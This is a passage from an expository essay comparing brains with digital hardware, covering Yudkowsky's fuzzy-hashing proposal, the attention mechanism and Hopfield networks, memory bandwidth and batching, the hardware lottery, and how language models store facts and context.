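| Brain, fastest axons (150 metres per second) | 5 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 0.2 |
| Brain, thin axons (1 metre per second) | 5 milliseconds | 150 milliseconds | 30 |
| Processor reading main memory | 0.5 nanoseconds | 10 to 100 nanoseconds | 20 to 200 |
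| Two PCs exchanging a message | 0.5 nanoseconds | 50 microseconds | 100,000 |

Yudkowsky put the brain's S at roughly 1, "in theory, at least". He recognised that fast axons take up a lot of space, so a brain can't connect every part to every other part and has to be modular. Sandberg's later post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives delays of a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds and a top firing rate of 100 spikes a second, so S ranges from well below 1 to about 10.

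The communication delay between two PCs is a problem for Goertzel's claim that computer networks naturally resemble brains. A network of PCs may have a similar pattern of connections, but each PC could take 100,000 steps while waiting for a message.

A computer with a high S can still be fast in absolute terms. At 100 nanoseconds a read, a processor can follow a chain of 10 million memory reads a second, each dependent on the last, which is 50,000 times a neuron's 200 steps a second. But the processor could have done 200 steps of arithmetic during each read. This favours methods that calculate a lot to decide exactly what to fetch and then fetch very little.

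### Fuzzy hashing

Yudkowsky suggested a method he called "fuzzy hashing". In ordinary hashing, a program calculates a number from an item and stores the item at the address with that number. To find the item again, it repeats the calculation and goes straight to that address. But most hash functions give similar items unrelated addresses, so looking up a slightly different version of the item leads to the wrong address. A fuzzy hash gives similar items the same address.

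Suppose a computer remembers four animals by their answers to seven yes-or-no questions, and then encounters a seal.

| Animal | Fur | Wings | Lives in or on water | Lays eggs | Four legs | Eats meat | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Dog | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Swan | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Salmon | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
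| Seal (the cue) | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

If the address consists of the answers about fur, water and legs, the wolf and the dog share the address yes-no-yes, and the swan and the salmon share no-yes-no. A fox would also get yes-no-yes, so the computer would find the wolf and the dog without looking at the other two. The seal's address, yes-yes-no, is empty, so the computer finds nothing, even though the seal shares five of its seven answers with the wolf and five with the salmon.

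It helps to file each animal a second time, under different questions. If the second address records whether the animal has wings, eats meat and is kept as a pet, the seal, the wolf and the salmon all have the address no-yes-no.

The saving is much greater in a large memory. Suppose a computer stores a million memories, each as 100 yes-or-no answers, and files every memory under 40 addresses, each based on 20 answers chosen at random. Twenty answers give about a million possible addresses, so if unrelated memories have random answers, each address holds about one memory. A search then takes 40 lookups and about 40 comparisons, instead of a million comparisons. If each lookup and each comparison takes 100 nanoseconds, the search takes about 8 microseconds.

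This faster search often misses weaker resemblances. It finds a memory that matches the cue on 90 of the 100 answers about 98 per cent of the time, but finds one that matches on 75 only about 6 per cent of the time. A full comparison would easily pick out the weaker match, because fewer than one unrelated memory in a million would match on 75 answers by chance. Yudkowsky expected this kind of failure. He wrote that a mind with such a memory might recognise things only within clusters of related experience, and might often miss associations that seem obvious to people, where "obvious" means easy for a human brain to compute.

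Yudkowsky suggested that such a mind might compensate with longer chains of reasoning. In the example, the cue and the weaker match differ on 25 answers. If the computer also holds two memories that lie between them, it can cover the distance in steps of 8, 8 and 9 differences, and all three searches succeed about 99 per cent of the time. Together they take about 24 microseconds, roughly a two-hundredth of a neuron's tick. This works only if suitable intermediate memories exist and the computer picks the right one at each step. He left open whether the mind as a whole would "function well enough to get by".

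This method does not fully support Yudkowsky's argument, because it needs very few sequential steps. Forty groups of neurons could calculate the 40 addresses at the same time, so a brain could use the method too. Yudkowsky had in mind a hash that needs too many sequential steps for neurons to finish in time, but he did not supply one.

A search that moves from memory to memory is closer to what he wanted. The computer starts at any memory, checks a list of ten similar ones, moves to whichever is closest to the cue, and repeats. Each move depends on the one before. With ten reads per move and 100 nanoseconds per read, 100 moves take about a tenth of a millisecond, while 100 steps at a neuron's pace take half a second.

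### Fragile code and tolerant neurons

Yudkowsky thought a designer would also have to replace the brain's tolerance of small errors. He described most code written by people as "crystalline", because a single failure can break its long chains of interdependent steps. Von Neumann had noticed a similar contrast in how brains and computers represent numbers. In a computer, changing one binary digit can turn 100 into 228, and if the program uses that number to find its next instruction, it may crash.

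Yudkowsky traced this difference in error tolerance to how each system comes about. Evolution builds an organism through a long series of successful mutations, each a small change that left a working organism, and this favours designs in which small changes do little damage. A programmer translates a goal into code, which has no history of surviving random changes. Yudkowsky doubted that new programming languages would remove the difference, so an AI's designers would have to build in error tolerance deliberately.

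This argument confuses the substrate with the algorithm. Yudkowsky noted that artificial neural networks are easier to train than ordinary code, and those networks usually run on digital chips. The fragility he described comes mainly from a style of programming, so designers can avoid much of it without changing the hardware. A chip's transistors also fail so rarely that a digital mind has little need to tolerate errors in its own processing. It still has to cope with messy data and keep working after small changes during learning.

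Yudkowsky listed other things that each substrate probably makes easy. He thought neural circuits naturally complete partial patterns, recognise resemblances and repetitions, sort experiences into clusters, improve at recurring problems, learn from training and do many things in parallel. Computers are better at storing and transforming information without loss, calculating very precisely, recording and inspecting their own operations, and running procedures with many repetitions and branches. They can also perform hundreds of millions of steps in sequence every second, which he called "massive serialism". The designer had to use these strengths to make up for the missing neural ones.

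Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to the senses. Much of human vision involves working out which objects produced the light that reached the eye. A young AI in a simulated world could receive an exact description of the objects instead, so he recommended skipping that work. He suggested starting with a sense for colliding billiard balls, one for a Go board of 100 by 100 points, or one for computer code.

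### Objections to the serial design

Ben Houston, a fourth-year student of cognitive science and neuroscience, sent Yudkowsky a detailed reply the day after Yudkowsky announced a draft on the SL4 mailing list (Houston, 2002, *RE*). Yudkowsky had written that human thought is parallel at its lower levels but serial in its overall flow. Houston thought it was parallel at every level, with only a few bottlenecks, such as speech, that force things into sequence. If so, a serial machine would have to replace much more than memory association. Houston presented his view as an opinion and gave no experimental evidence.

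Houston also disputed the numbers, writing that some neurons can fire about 1,000 times a second and that 200 was probably closer to the median. Raising the limit from 200 steps a second to 1,000 makes little difference beside a computer's 2 billion. He also thought S was at least 5 in the central nervous system, because signals usually pass through a chain of neurons instead of a single long axon. This correction is reasonable, but it still leaves the brain well below a processor reading main memory.

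Houston also explained memory differently. He suggested that a group of neurons registers a match when a stimulus makes the group fire much more easily, as a glass vibrates at its natural frequency. No neuron would need to compare anything explicitly, but every group would still respond to the cue at once, so the contrast with a computer that has to fetch its memories would remain.

A more serious difficulty is that parallel computing, according to Houston, is expensive in general but can be cheap for one fixed procedure. He wrote that drug researchers were already using special-purpose parallel machines that performed trillions of operations a second and cost less than a million dollars. A designer who can buy hardware that makes the full comparison quickly has less reason to accept a memory that misses things. Attention in current language models makes such a comparison, between the current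 item and everything in its context.

Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, a post from a time when programmers were starting to use graphics chips for general computing, presents the choice in terms of Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a task must run in sequence, N processors can speed up the whole task by at most:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With 1,000 processors, a task that is 10 per cent serial runs at most 9.9 times as fast, and one that is 1 per cent serial at most 91 times as fast. Parallel hardware therefore helps greatly only if intelligence is almost entirely parallel. *HEPP* concludes that it probably is, because the brain is enormously parallel and vision, search and statistics all divide well among processors. On that basis, the hardware for AI was "basically here".

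Yudkowsky's 200-step limit partly supports this conclusion. Whatever a person can do in under a second must be possible in a short sequence of steps, given enough processors. The same does not follow for tasks that take a person minutes or hours, such as writing a proof. The success of parallel methods also does not show that a serial method would be worse on a machine that can take billions of steps a second.

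### Yudkowsky's later view of the paper

In *Re*, another email to the SL4 list, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that many of his opinions had changed since 2002. He still considered the paper a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved, but he no longer accepted "complexity" as an explanation unless he could say specifically what was complex. He did not mention fuzzy hashing. He still thought the hardware contrast was important, and challenged his correspondent to try, just by thinking, to make his own neurons run at 200 megahertz instead of 200 hertz, or do arithmetic without noise.

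Yudkowsky criticised his earlier work more sharply in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008). He recalled that in 2002 he had believed he was writing about AI and opposed human-like designs, but he had still been looking to the human brain for inspiration. The fuzzy-hashing argument fits that description, because he changed how a mind would find associated memories but assumed that a digital mind would need human-style memory association.

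## Attention on graphics processors

Most current language models compare the word they are working on with all the text before it, many times for every word they produce. Yudkowsky's fuzzy hashing was meant to avoid such full comparisons. They became practical because digital hardware became massively parallel, a change that the designers of minds for ordinary PCs had not planned for.

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The text it works from is its context, and the numbers it learned in training are its weights. Most current models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer is a stack of similar layers. In each layer, attention passes information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately.

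### How attention works

Each token enters a layer as a list of numbers representing what the model has computed about it so far. The layer multiplies this list by each of three tables of weights to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. The query describes the kind of information relevant to the current token, the key describes the kind of information a token contains, and the value is the information it passes on.

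Suppose a model is processing the word "it" in "The cat saw the mouse in the kitchen, and it…", and only three earlier words matter. The numbers in this example are invented. The query for "it" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Word | Key | Match with query | Match ÷ √4 | Share | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 66.5% | (10, 0) |
| mouse | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 24.5% | (0, 10) |
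| kitchen | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 9.0% | (10, 10) |

The match is the dot product of the query and the key. The layer multiplies each number in the query by the number in the same position in the key, then adds the results. For "cat" this is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. The layer divides each match by the square root of the length of the lists, here √4 = 2, so "cat" scores 2. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so "cat" gets 7.39 out of 11.11, or 66.5 per cent.

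The output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. It comes to about (7.6, 3.3), mostly the cat's value with some of the other two mixed in. For many tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V and lists of length d, the whole calculation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Dividing the scores by √d keeps them in a useful range. The dot product of two random lists of 64 numbers is typically about eight times as large as the product of two single numbers. Without the division, softmax would often give nearly all the attention to one item. Small changes to the weights would then have almost no effect, which would slow learning.

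A weighted average also blurs the things it combines. To counter this, Vaswani and colleagues ran eight smaller attention calculations, or heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own tables of weights. One head can then pick out the subject of a sentence while another picks out its verb. When a model learns to produce text, each token may draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the layer sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which reduces their shares of the average to zero.

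### Attention as a content-addressable memory

Attention searches by resemblance, as a content-addressable memory does, and the link between the two is mathematically precise. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between its on-off units. When the network starts from a damaged version of a pattern, the units keep switching until they settle, ideally on the original. A network of 1,000 units can hold only about 138 random patterns, even if small errors are allowed.

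Later versions store far more by giving close matches much more influence. The original network in effect squares each match, so a match of 4 counts four times as much as a match of 2. With exponentials it counts more than seven times as much. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential version from on-off units to continuous numbers. If X is the table of stored patterns and ξ is the cue, one update of their network is:

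ξ′ = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

β sets how strongly the network favours the best match. If β is 1/√d, the update is the attention formula, with the cue as the query and the stored patterns as both keys and values. In a transformer the keys and values differ, because they come from separate tables of weights. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) therefore states the equivalence for a single head whose tables leave the lists unchanged. Ramsauer and colleagues cover the general case by applying learned tables to the patterns before the update and to the result after it.

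The same formula can recall one item or average several, depending on β. In the example, with β at ½ as above, the cat's share is 66.5 per cent. With β at 2, it is 98 per cent, and the network returns the cat's entry almost unmixed. With β at 0.05, the shares are 37, 33 and 30 per cent, so the result is close to a plain average.

One update is normally enough to retrieve a pattern that is well separated from the others, because the error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. This matters because a transformer runs each layer only once per token and cannot repeat the update until the result settles. When several patterns are similar, the network returns a blend of them instead. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average over all the patterns and that heads in higher layers average over a subset, so much of what attention does is closer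 to summarising than to recalling a single memory.

They also proved that the number of patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the length of the lists. But with their settings for lists of 75 numbers, the formula gives a minimum of only about 11 patterns, at a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure. The true capacity may be much higher.

Attention thus lets a digital system recall memories in a way that once seemed natural only to brains, but it stores them differently. Hopfield's original network superimposes all its patterns in a single set of connections, much as a brain may do in its synapses. The newer version stores each pattern separately and compares the cue with every one, so a chip has to fetch them all from memory. The equivalence is between two formulas, so it is not evidence that brains use attention.

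### Operations per byte

Whether a calculation suits an accelerator depends largely on how much arithmetic the chip can do with each byte it fetches. *How To Scale Your Model*, an online textbook by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls this ratio arithmetic intensity. Its chapter *All About Rooflines* explains that a chip can usually fetch data and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a task takes.

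NVIDIA rates the Rubin chip at 4,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and its memory at 19.2 terabytes a second, slightly below the 22 terabytes quoted earlier for the same chip. That is about 208 operations per byte. A task needs at least that ratio to keep the arithmetic units busy; otherwise they are sometimes idle while data arrives from memory.

The table below applies this to three tasks. The language model in the table has 100 billion 16-bit weights, 200 gigabytes in total, and uses all of them for every token.

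| Task | Operations | Bytes moved | Operations per byte | Time for arithmetic | Time for moving data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices | 1.1 trillion | 403 million | 2,731 | 0.27 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Generate one token for one user | 200 billion | 200 billion | 1 | 0.05 ms | 10.4 ms |
| Generate one token for each of 208 users | 42 trillion | 200 billion | 208 | 10.4 ms | 10.4 ms |

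Multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) suits the chip because every number is used in thousands of calculations. If each matrix has N rows and N columns, the multiplication takes about 2N³ operations, but the chip moves only 3N² numbers (two matrices in and one out). At two bytes a number, that is N/3 operations per byte, so doubling N doubles the ratio. In practice the ratio is lower, because large matrices don't fit in the small memory beside the arithmetic units and the chip has to load parts of them more than once. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* says that this unusual increase in the ratio with matrix size "explains in large part" why designers use networks dominated by matrix multiplication. As matrices shrink, arithmetic time falls faster than the time for reading and writing, until memory becomes the bottleneck, according to Epoch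 AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

Generating a token for one user is far less efficient. The chip fetches each weight and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. In the example, the arithmetic takes only about half a per cent of the time it takes to move the data. The user gets at most 96 tokens a second, and a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would not raise that limit.

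Batching helps because the chip uses each weight for many users before fetching the next. With 208 users, the chip does 208 times as much arithmetic for the same fetched bytes and produces about 20,000 tokens a second in total, while each user still gets 96. The number needed varies with the hardware. How To Scale Your Model gives thresholds of about 240 tokens for one of Google's chips and about 300 for NVIDIA's H100, an older chip than Rubin. Lower precision can raise the threshold. Rubin is more than four times as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but 8-bit weights only halve the data it has to fetch, so it would need about 456 users.

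This arithmetic leaves out the stored keys and values of each user's context. Because every context is different, the chip has to fetch them separately for each user. *How To Scale Your Model* analyses a similar case, in which every item in a batch needs its own matrix, and finds that the ratio stays at about 2 operations per byte for 8-bit numbers, however large the batch. *What is your GPU*, from the Belgian chip research centre imec, says that memory bandwidth almost always limits the speed of generating tokens.

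Measurements on chips suggest that batching helps less than the simple calculation implies, because output stops rising beyond a certain batch size. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) reports that in large batches the memory connection was still the main bottleneck and most of the chip's arithmetic capacity went unused. Engineers had usually assumed that output stopped rising because the arithmetic units were fully busy.

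Running hundreds of unrelated conversations at once through a language model on a chip takes much less chip time per conversation than running one. This batching has no counterpart in a brain, which has no weights to fetch and so gains nothing from running several trains of thought through the same connections. Goertzel expected a digital mind to have hundreds of simultaneous trains of thought. Batching makes something like that efficient, although users' conversations are separate and do not form a single mind.

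Training and reading depend less on combining work from many users to keep the processor busy. A transformer can process all the tokens of an existing text together, and the main matrix multiplications are the same whether 4,096 tokens come from one text or from many. The mismatch with the hardware appears mainly when the model writes, because each new token depends on the last.

### The hardware lottery

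Transformers may have succeeded because they fit the available accelerators so closely. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is the long delay before researchers accepted neural networks with many layers. Most of the necessary methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled large matrix multiplications badly. Specialised machines rarely helped, because they were expensive and had no consumer market to pay for their development. Some were also designed for other kinds of AI. Hooker says the Connection Machine, which Goertzel later found awkward to program, was better suited to logic programming than to neural networks.

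Companies developed graphics processors to draw images for video games, a task that requires many simple operations at once. In the 2000s, researchers began using these processors for neural networks. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

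This history is good evidence that a method can fail for lack of suitable hardware, but weaker evidence for the other half of the idea, that the losing methods would have been just as good on different machines. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware, and offers capsule networks as a possible current example of a method held back in this way. They were designed for image recognition, to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts form wholes. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance drops sharply on accelerators built for matrix multiplication. Nobody knows whether they would have beaten their rivals if accelerators had suited them.

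The fit between hardware and a model design can be a result of the design's success as well as a cause. Games companies did not have neural networks in mind, so the original match was luck. Chip makers have since designed accelerators around matrix multiplication because neural networks use so much of it. Rubin's suitability for transformers is therefore weak evidence of why transformers originally succeeded.

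### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

Before 2017, the leading language systems were recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and update a running summary of it, called the hidden state. Their replacement by transformers is a useful test of the hardware lottery, because "Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017) gives two reasons for preferring transformers, only one of which depends on hardware.

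A recurrent network can't calculate its hundredth state until it has the ninety-ninth. For that part of the calculation, a single text gives the graphics processor only one token's work at a time, which is as inefficient as generating text for one user. Training on hundreds of texts at once would help, but Vaswani and colleagues note that memory limits this when the texts are long.

Attention takes fewer operations than a recurrent layer on short texts and more on long ones. For a text of n tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, a recurrent layer takes roughly nd² operations and an attention layer roughly n²d. With lists of 512 numbers, attention takes about a tenth as many operations for a 50-token sentence, but about 200 times as many for a text of 100,000 tokens. On long texts, its advantage in training is that the chip can do the operations in parallel.

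The other reason is that attention would make connections between distant words easier to learn on any machine. In a recurrent network, information from the first word must pass through 99 updates to reach the hundredth. If each update preserved 95 per cent of it, about 0.6 per cent would be left. The signals that adjust the weights in training must pass back through the same updates. Attention connects the two words in one step.

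The translation results from 2017 help separate these reasons because they include ConvS2S, a convolutional network that combines neighbouring words in several stages. Like a transformer, it can process all positions in parallel, but distant words are still many steps apart. The scores below are for English to German and measure overlap with human translations (higher is better).

| System | Design | Processes all positions at once in training | Score | Estimated training operations |
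|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL | recurrent | no | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S | convolutional | yes | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Small transformer | attention | yes | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large transformer | attention | yes | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Attention seems to have improved learning as well as speed. ConvS2S also processed words in parallel, but it was only slightly better than the recurrent system, and the small transformer beat it by about 2 points with a third of the estimated training computation. The comparison is rough, because different teams built and tuned the systems. The small transformer scored 38.1 from English to French, below GNMT + RL's 39.9, though with far less training.

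The matching training figures for GNMT + RL and the large transformer don't settle the question either. Vaswani and colleagues trained the large transformer for 3.5 days on eight chips. Dividing its total operations by the time and the number of chips gives about 9.5 trillion operations a second per chip, close to the chip's maximum. The totals therefore look like estimates of what the chips could have done in the time. If so, the total for a recurrent network would be the same even if it left its chips half idle.

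Hardware influenced the details of attention. The main alternative to the dot product was additive attention, which uses a small network to compare queries and keys. Vaswani and colleagues chose the dot product because highly optimised code for matrix multiplication made it much faster in practice and let it use less memory. Additive attention worked better when the queries and keys were long lists of numbers, so they added the division by √d to compensate.

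Recurrence has since returned in forms that suit parallel chips. Among the designs that followed the transformer, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, list the recurrent network xLSTM and Mamba, a "state-space" model that also carries a running summary. In Mamba and similar models, each update multiplies the old state by something and adds something, so two updates combine into one of the same form:

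a₂(a₁s + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)s + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

A chip can combine neighbouring pairs of updates, then pairs of those pairs, and so complete 1,024 updates in about 10 rounds. Older recurrent networks can't use this method because they apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step. Newer designs use less flexible updates so that accelerators can compute them quickly.

### Backpropagation and the hardware

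Neural networks of all these kinds normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error in the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, 2 and then 3. An input of 1 becomes 2 and then 6, but the right answer is 7. Raising the first weight by 0.1 would raise the output by 0.3, because the second weight triples the change, while the same increase in the second weight would add only 0.2. Backpropagation calculates these effects for every weight and adjusts each one accordingly.

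To adjust the first weight correctly, the procedure needs the value of the second. This is easy on a chip, because all the weights are in a memory that any part of the calculation can read. A synapse has no known way to read the strength of another synapse further along. So although separate memory makes computers inefficient at fetching weights, it helps them learn this way.

Al Mubasher and Awad apply Hooker's idea to backpropagation and argue that it dominates partly because it fits the hardware. It consists largely of big matrix multiplications, it works on batches, and accelerators have enough memory bandwidth to make storing the intermediate results tolerable. Learning rules closer to biology update each connection using information available at that connection, often at irregular times, and usually leave much of an accelerator unused.

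The rival explanation is that backpropagation learns better, and the accuracy figures in the same survey give it considerable support. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, feedback alignment reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy. Feedback alignment replaces the later weights in the backward calculation with fixed random numbers, so in the example above it would not need the 3. Poor use of the chip slows training but does not by itself make a trained network less accurate. It could still lower accuracy indirectly, by limiting how long researchers can train and tune a method.

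Some alternatives come much closer to matching backpropagation. Weight Mirror, which gradually brings the backward weights into line with the forward ones, had an error rate of 23.4 per cent on ImageNet, against 22.9 for backpropagation. Product Feedback Alignment reached 69.3 per cent accuracy on a smaller network, against 69.7 for backpropagation. Both work by approximating the adjustments that backpropagation would make. Better learning can explain why researchers prefer backpropagation to purely local rules, but its advantage over these approximations is so small that existing hardware and software may be enough to explain why most researchers don't switch.

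Intel's Loihi, a chip designed for local learning, keeps connection strengths close to the circuits that use them and can adjust them on the chip. Al Mubasher and Awad report that engineers still train large networks for such chips on graphics processors, using a form of backpropagation, and then transfer the result. If unsuitable hardware were the only obstacle to local learning rules, they should have caught up with backpropagation on these chips. The continued use of backpropagation therefore counts against a purely hardware explanation, though graphics processors have had far more money and software behind them.

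Backpropagation may not be the best possible way to learn. Hooker points out that brains rely on decentralised, local updates and need far fewer labelled examples than typical neural networks. Neuroscientists do not yet understand how these local updates produce useful changes overall. Even if they worked out the learning rule, it might run badly on a graphics processor.

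## How language models store and find what they know

Language models run on computers with separate memory and processors, the arrangement that worried Goertzel and Yudkowsky. They are therefore a good test of whether a digital mind has to be weak in distributed memory, in which everything stored can respond to a cue at once. A current model has at least three memories, and the answer depends on which one we consider.

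| Store | What it holds | How it gets there | How the model finds it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | general knowledge and skills | training, which ends before people use the model | no search: each token's numbers pass through the weights | moving the weights to the arithmetic units |
| Key-value cache | a record of the current context | the model adds an entry for each token it reads or writes | attention compares the current token with the entries | memory that grows with every token |
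| Documents and notes | text outside the model | someone, or the model itself, saves a file | a search program copies passages into the context | an extra step, and space in the context |

A language model recalls the capital of France from its weights. If the user pasted in a contract ten minutes ago, the model gets the landlord's name from its cache. It gets last night's football scores from a document search.

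### How much the weights can hold

Measuring what a model has memorised is hard because a model that completes a sentence correctly may have stored it or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, ruled out the second possibility by training models on random sequences, which have no underlying pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so each token held 11 bits of information (2 to the power 11 is 2,048) and each sequence held 704 bits.

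After training, the team calculated how many bits it would take to write down the sequences using the model's predictions. A model that has learned nothing gives every token a 1 in 2,048 chance, so each token still takes 11 bits. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half, that token takes only 1 bit, so the other 10 must be stored in the weights.

The team trained models of 100,000 to 20 million weights, each on larger and larger sets of sequences. Models with enough room memorised the small sets completely. With larger sets, the total amount memorised levelled off at the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million weights, this was about 25 million bits, which is some 35,700 sequences or 3.65 bits per weight. Across all the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues call this figure a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible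 use of the weights.

They also repeated the test with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones. Capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is not directly comparable with the 4.1 to 4.7 bits of a synapse, though the numbers are close. The synapse figure comes from counting distinguishable sizes, and by that measure a 16-bit weight holds 16 bits. The 3.6 bits are what a working network can give back, which nobody has measured for a brain.

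Other tests give lower values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per weight in a test of its own family of models on random data. Capacity evidently depends on the model's design and the material it stores.

The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights. At 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold 400 to 720 gigabytes, about a hundredth of the 50 to 60 terabytes estimated for the brain's synapses. The estimate for the model is a bold extrapolation from models 80,000 times smaller.

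### A memory spread through the network

A hundredth of a brain's nominal storage is still enough for a very broad memory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* quotes an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a huge public database, if training went through the facts 100 times. DeepSeek's largest model has more weights than that, though its training didn't consist of repeating Wikidata's facts.

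The amount of training text supports the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that learned from 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 250,000 years to read that much. This compares exposure to text rather than results on a test, but it is hard to see how any one person could match the model's range of facts.

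The model can't store its full training text, because at 3.6 bits per weight, its 8 billion weights have room for only one bit per 520 training tokens. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise individual passages until they run out of room, then start to share information between passages and learn general patterns.

A language model recalls facts from its weights in stages. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier research on the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". Researchers translated the model's numbers for the last token, "Wales", into words after each layer. The first two layers represented a country in the United Kingdom, the fourth a royal title, the fifth the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and the sixth Diana herself. The model identified her over these layers, without a separate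 lookup step.

Language models have an architecture that distributes memory, so it is wrong to say that digital minds lack distributed memory, although the storage is not perfectly spread out. Cheng and colleagues describe research that traces particular facts to the small networks inside particular layers, precisely enough for the editing methods ROME and MEMIT to change one fact without retraining the model.

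The claim still holds for the hardware, because recalling Diana means moving weights from memory chips to arithmetic units. Many large models move fewer weights by using a "mixture of experts", in which each layer has many alternative small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's largest model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights at a time, or 3 per cent. Most of the memory therefore plays no part in the response to a given cue.

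### Why new facts damage old ones

People learn new facts every day, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. A network with two weights, both equal to 1, shows why. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results.

The cue for an old fact is (1, 1), and the network gives the right answer, 2. The cue for a new fact is (1, 0), and the network gives 1 when the right answer is 3. Only the first weight affected that answer, so backpropagation raises only that weight, from 1 to 3. The new fact is now correct, but the old cue gives 3 + 1 = 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both facts right, but training reaches them only if it keeps including the old fact alongside the new one.

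Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A large model's facts share billions of weights, so its developers can't easily tell which old facts a new one will disturb, and they can't retrain the model on trillions of old tokens for every update. Models can lose skills this way too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an earlier report from the company, describes training one model on reasoning, tool use and human preferences in a single stage, because training in several stages often causes forgetting.

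Some researchers have tried to build models that learn while in use. *Titans* (2025), from a group at Google, adds a small network whose own weights change as the model reads. The more unexpected an input is, the more strongly this network stores it, an idea the researchers took from human memory. They report better results than transformers with the same context length, and say the design works on texts of more than 2 million tokens.

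An independent team rebuilt the system and got more mixed results. *Titans Revisited* (2025) confirms that the memory recovers some of the information lost when a model reads a text in separate chunks. But updating the memory while the rest of the model stayed fixed was not enough for meaningful learning during use. This is a serious limitation because the system's appeal was the prospect of adding a memory to an existing model without changing the rest of it.

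Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) went further in *Nested Learning*, treating a whole model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own stream of information. They report "promising results" for their module, Hope, on tests that include learning continually and taking in new knowledge. Neither Hope nor Titans is a model that picks up facts for months and keeps its old ones.

### What it costs to remember a conversation

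In practice, then, new information goes into the cache, where a new entry can't overwrite an old one. Each token adds a key and a value in every layer that uses full attention, so the size is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × length of each list × bytes per number

*Minima-KV* (2026) calculates how much memory Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, needs for the keys and values of its context. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, and the rest keep a running summary of fixed size. Each of the 16 has 4 key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value for every token, both lists of 256 two-byte numbers. That comes to 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. A context of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, needs 8.6 gigabytes.

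A model writes each cache entry once but rereads the whole cache for every token it produces, as *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) points out. Batching can't spread these reads across users, and the caches also limit the size of the batch. Qwen's weights take up 54 gigabytes of the Rubin chip's memory, which leaves room for only 27 users with contexts this long, far below the 208 needed to keep the arithmetic units busy. With 27 users, reading the caches takes four-fifths of the time for each step.

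Designers have made the cache much smaller. The table gives its size for a million tokens, even for models that don't accept that many. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculated the Llama figure from the model's published settings.

| Model | Bytes per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | about 328,000 | 328 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 | 69 gigabytes |
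| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 | 66 gigabytes |
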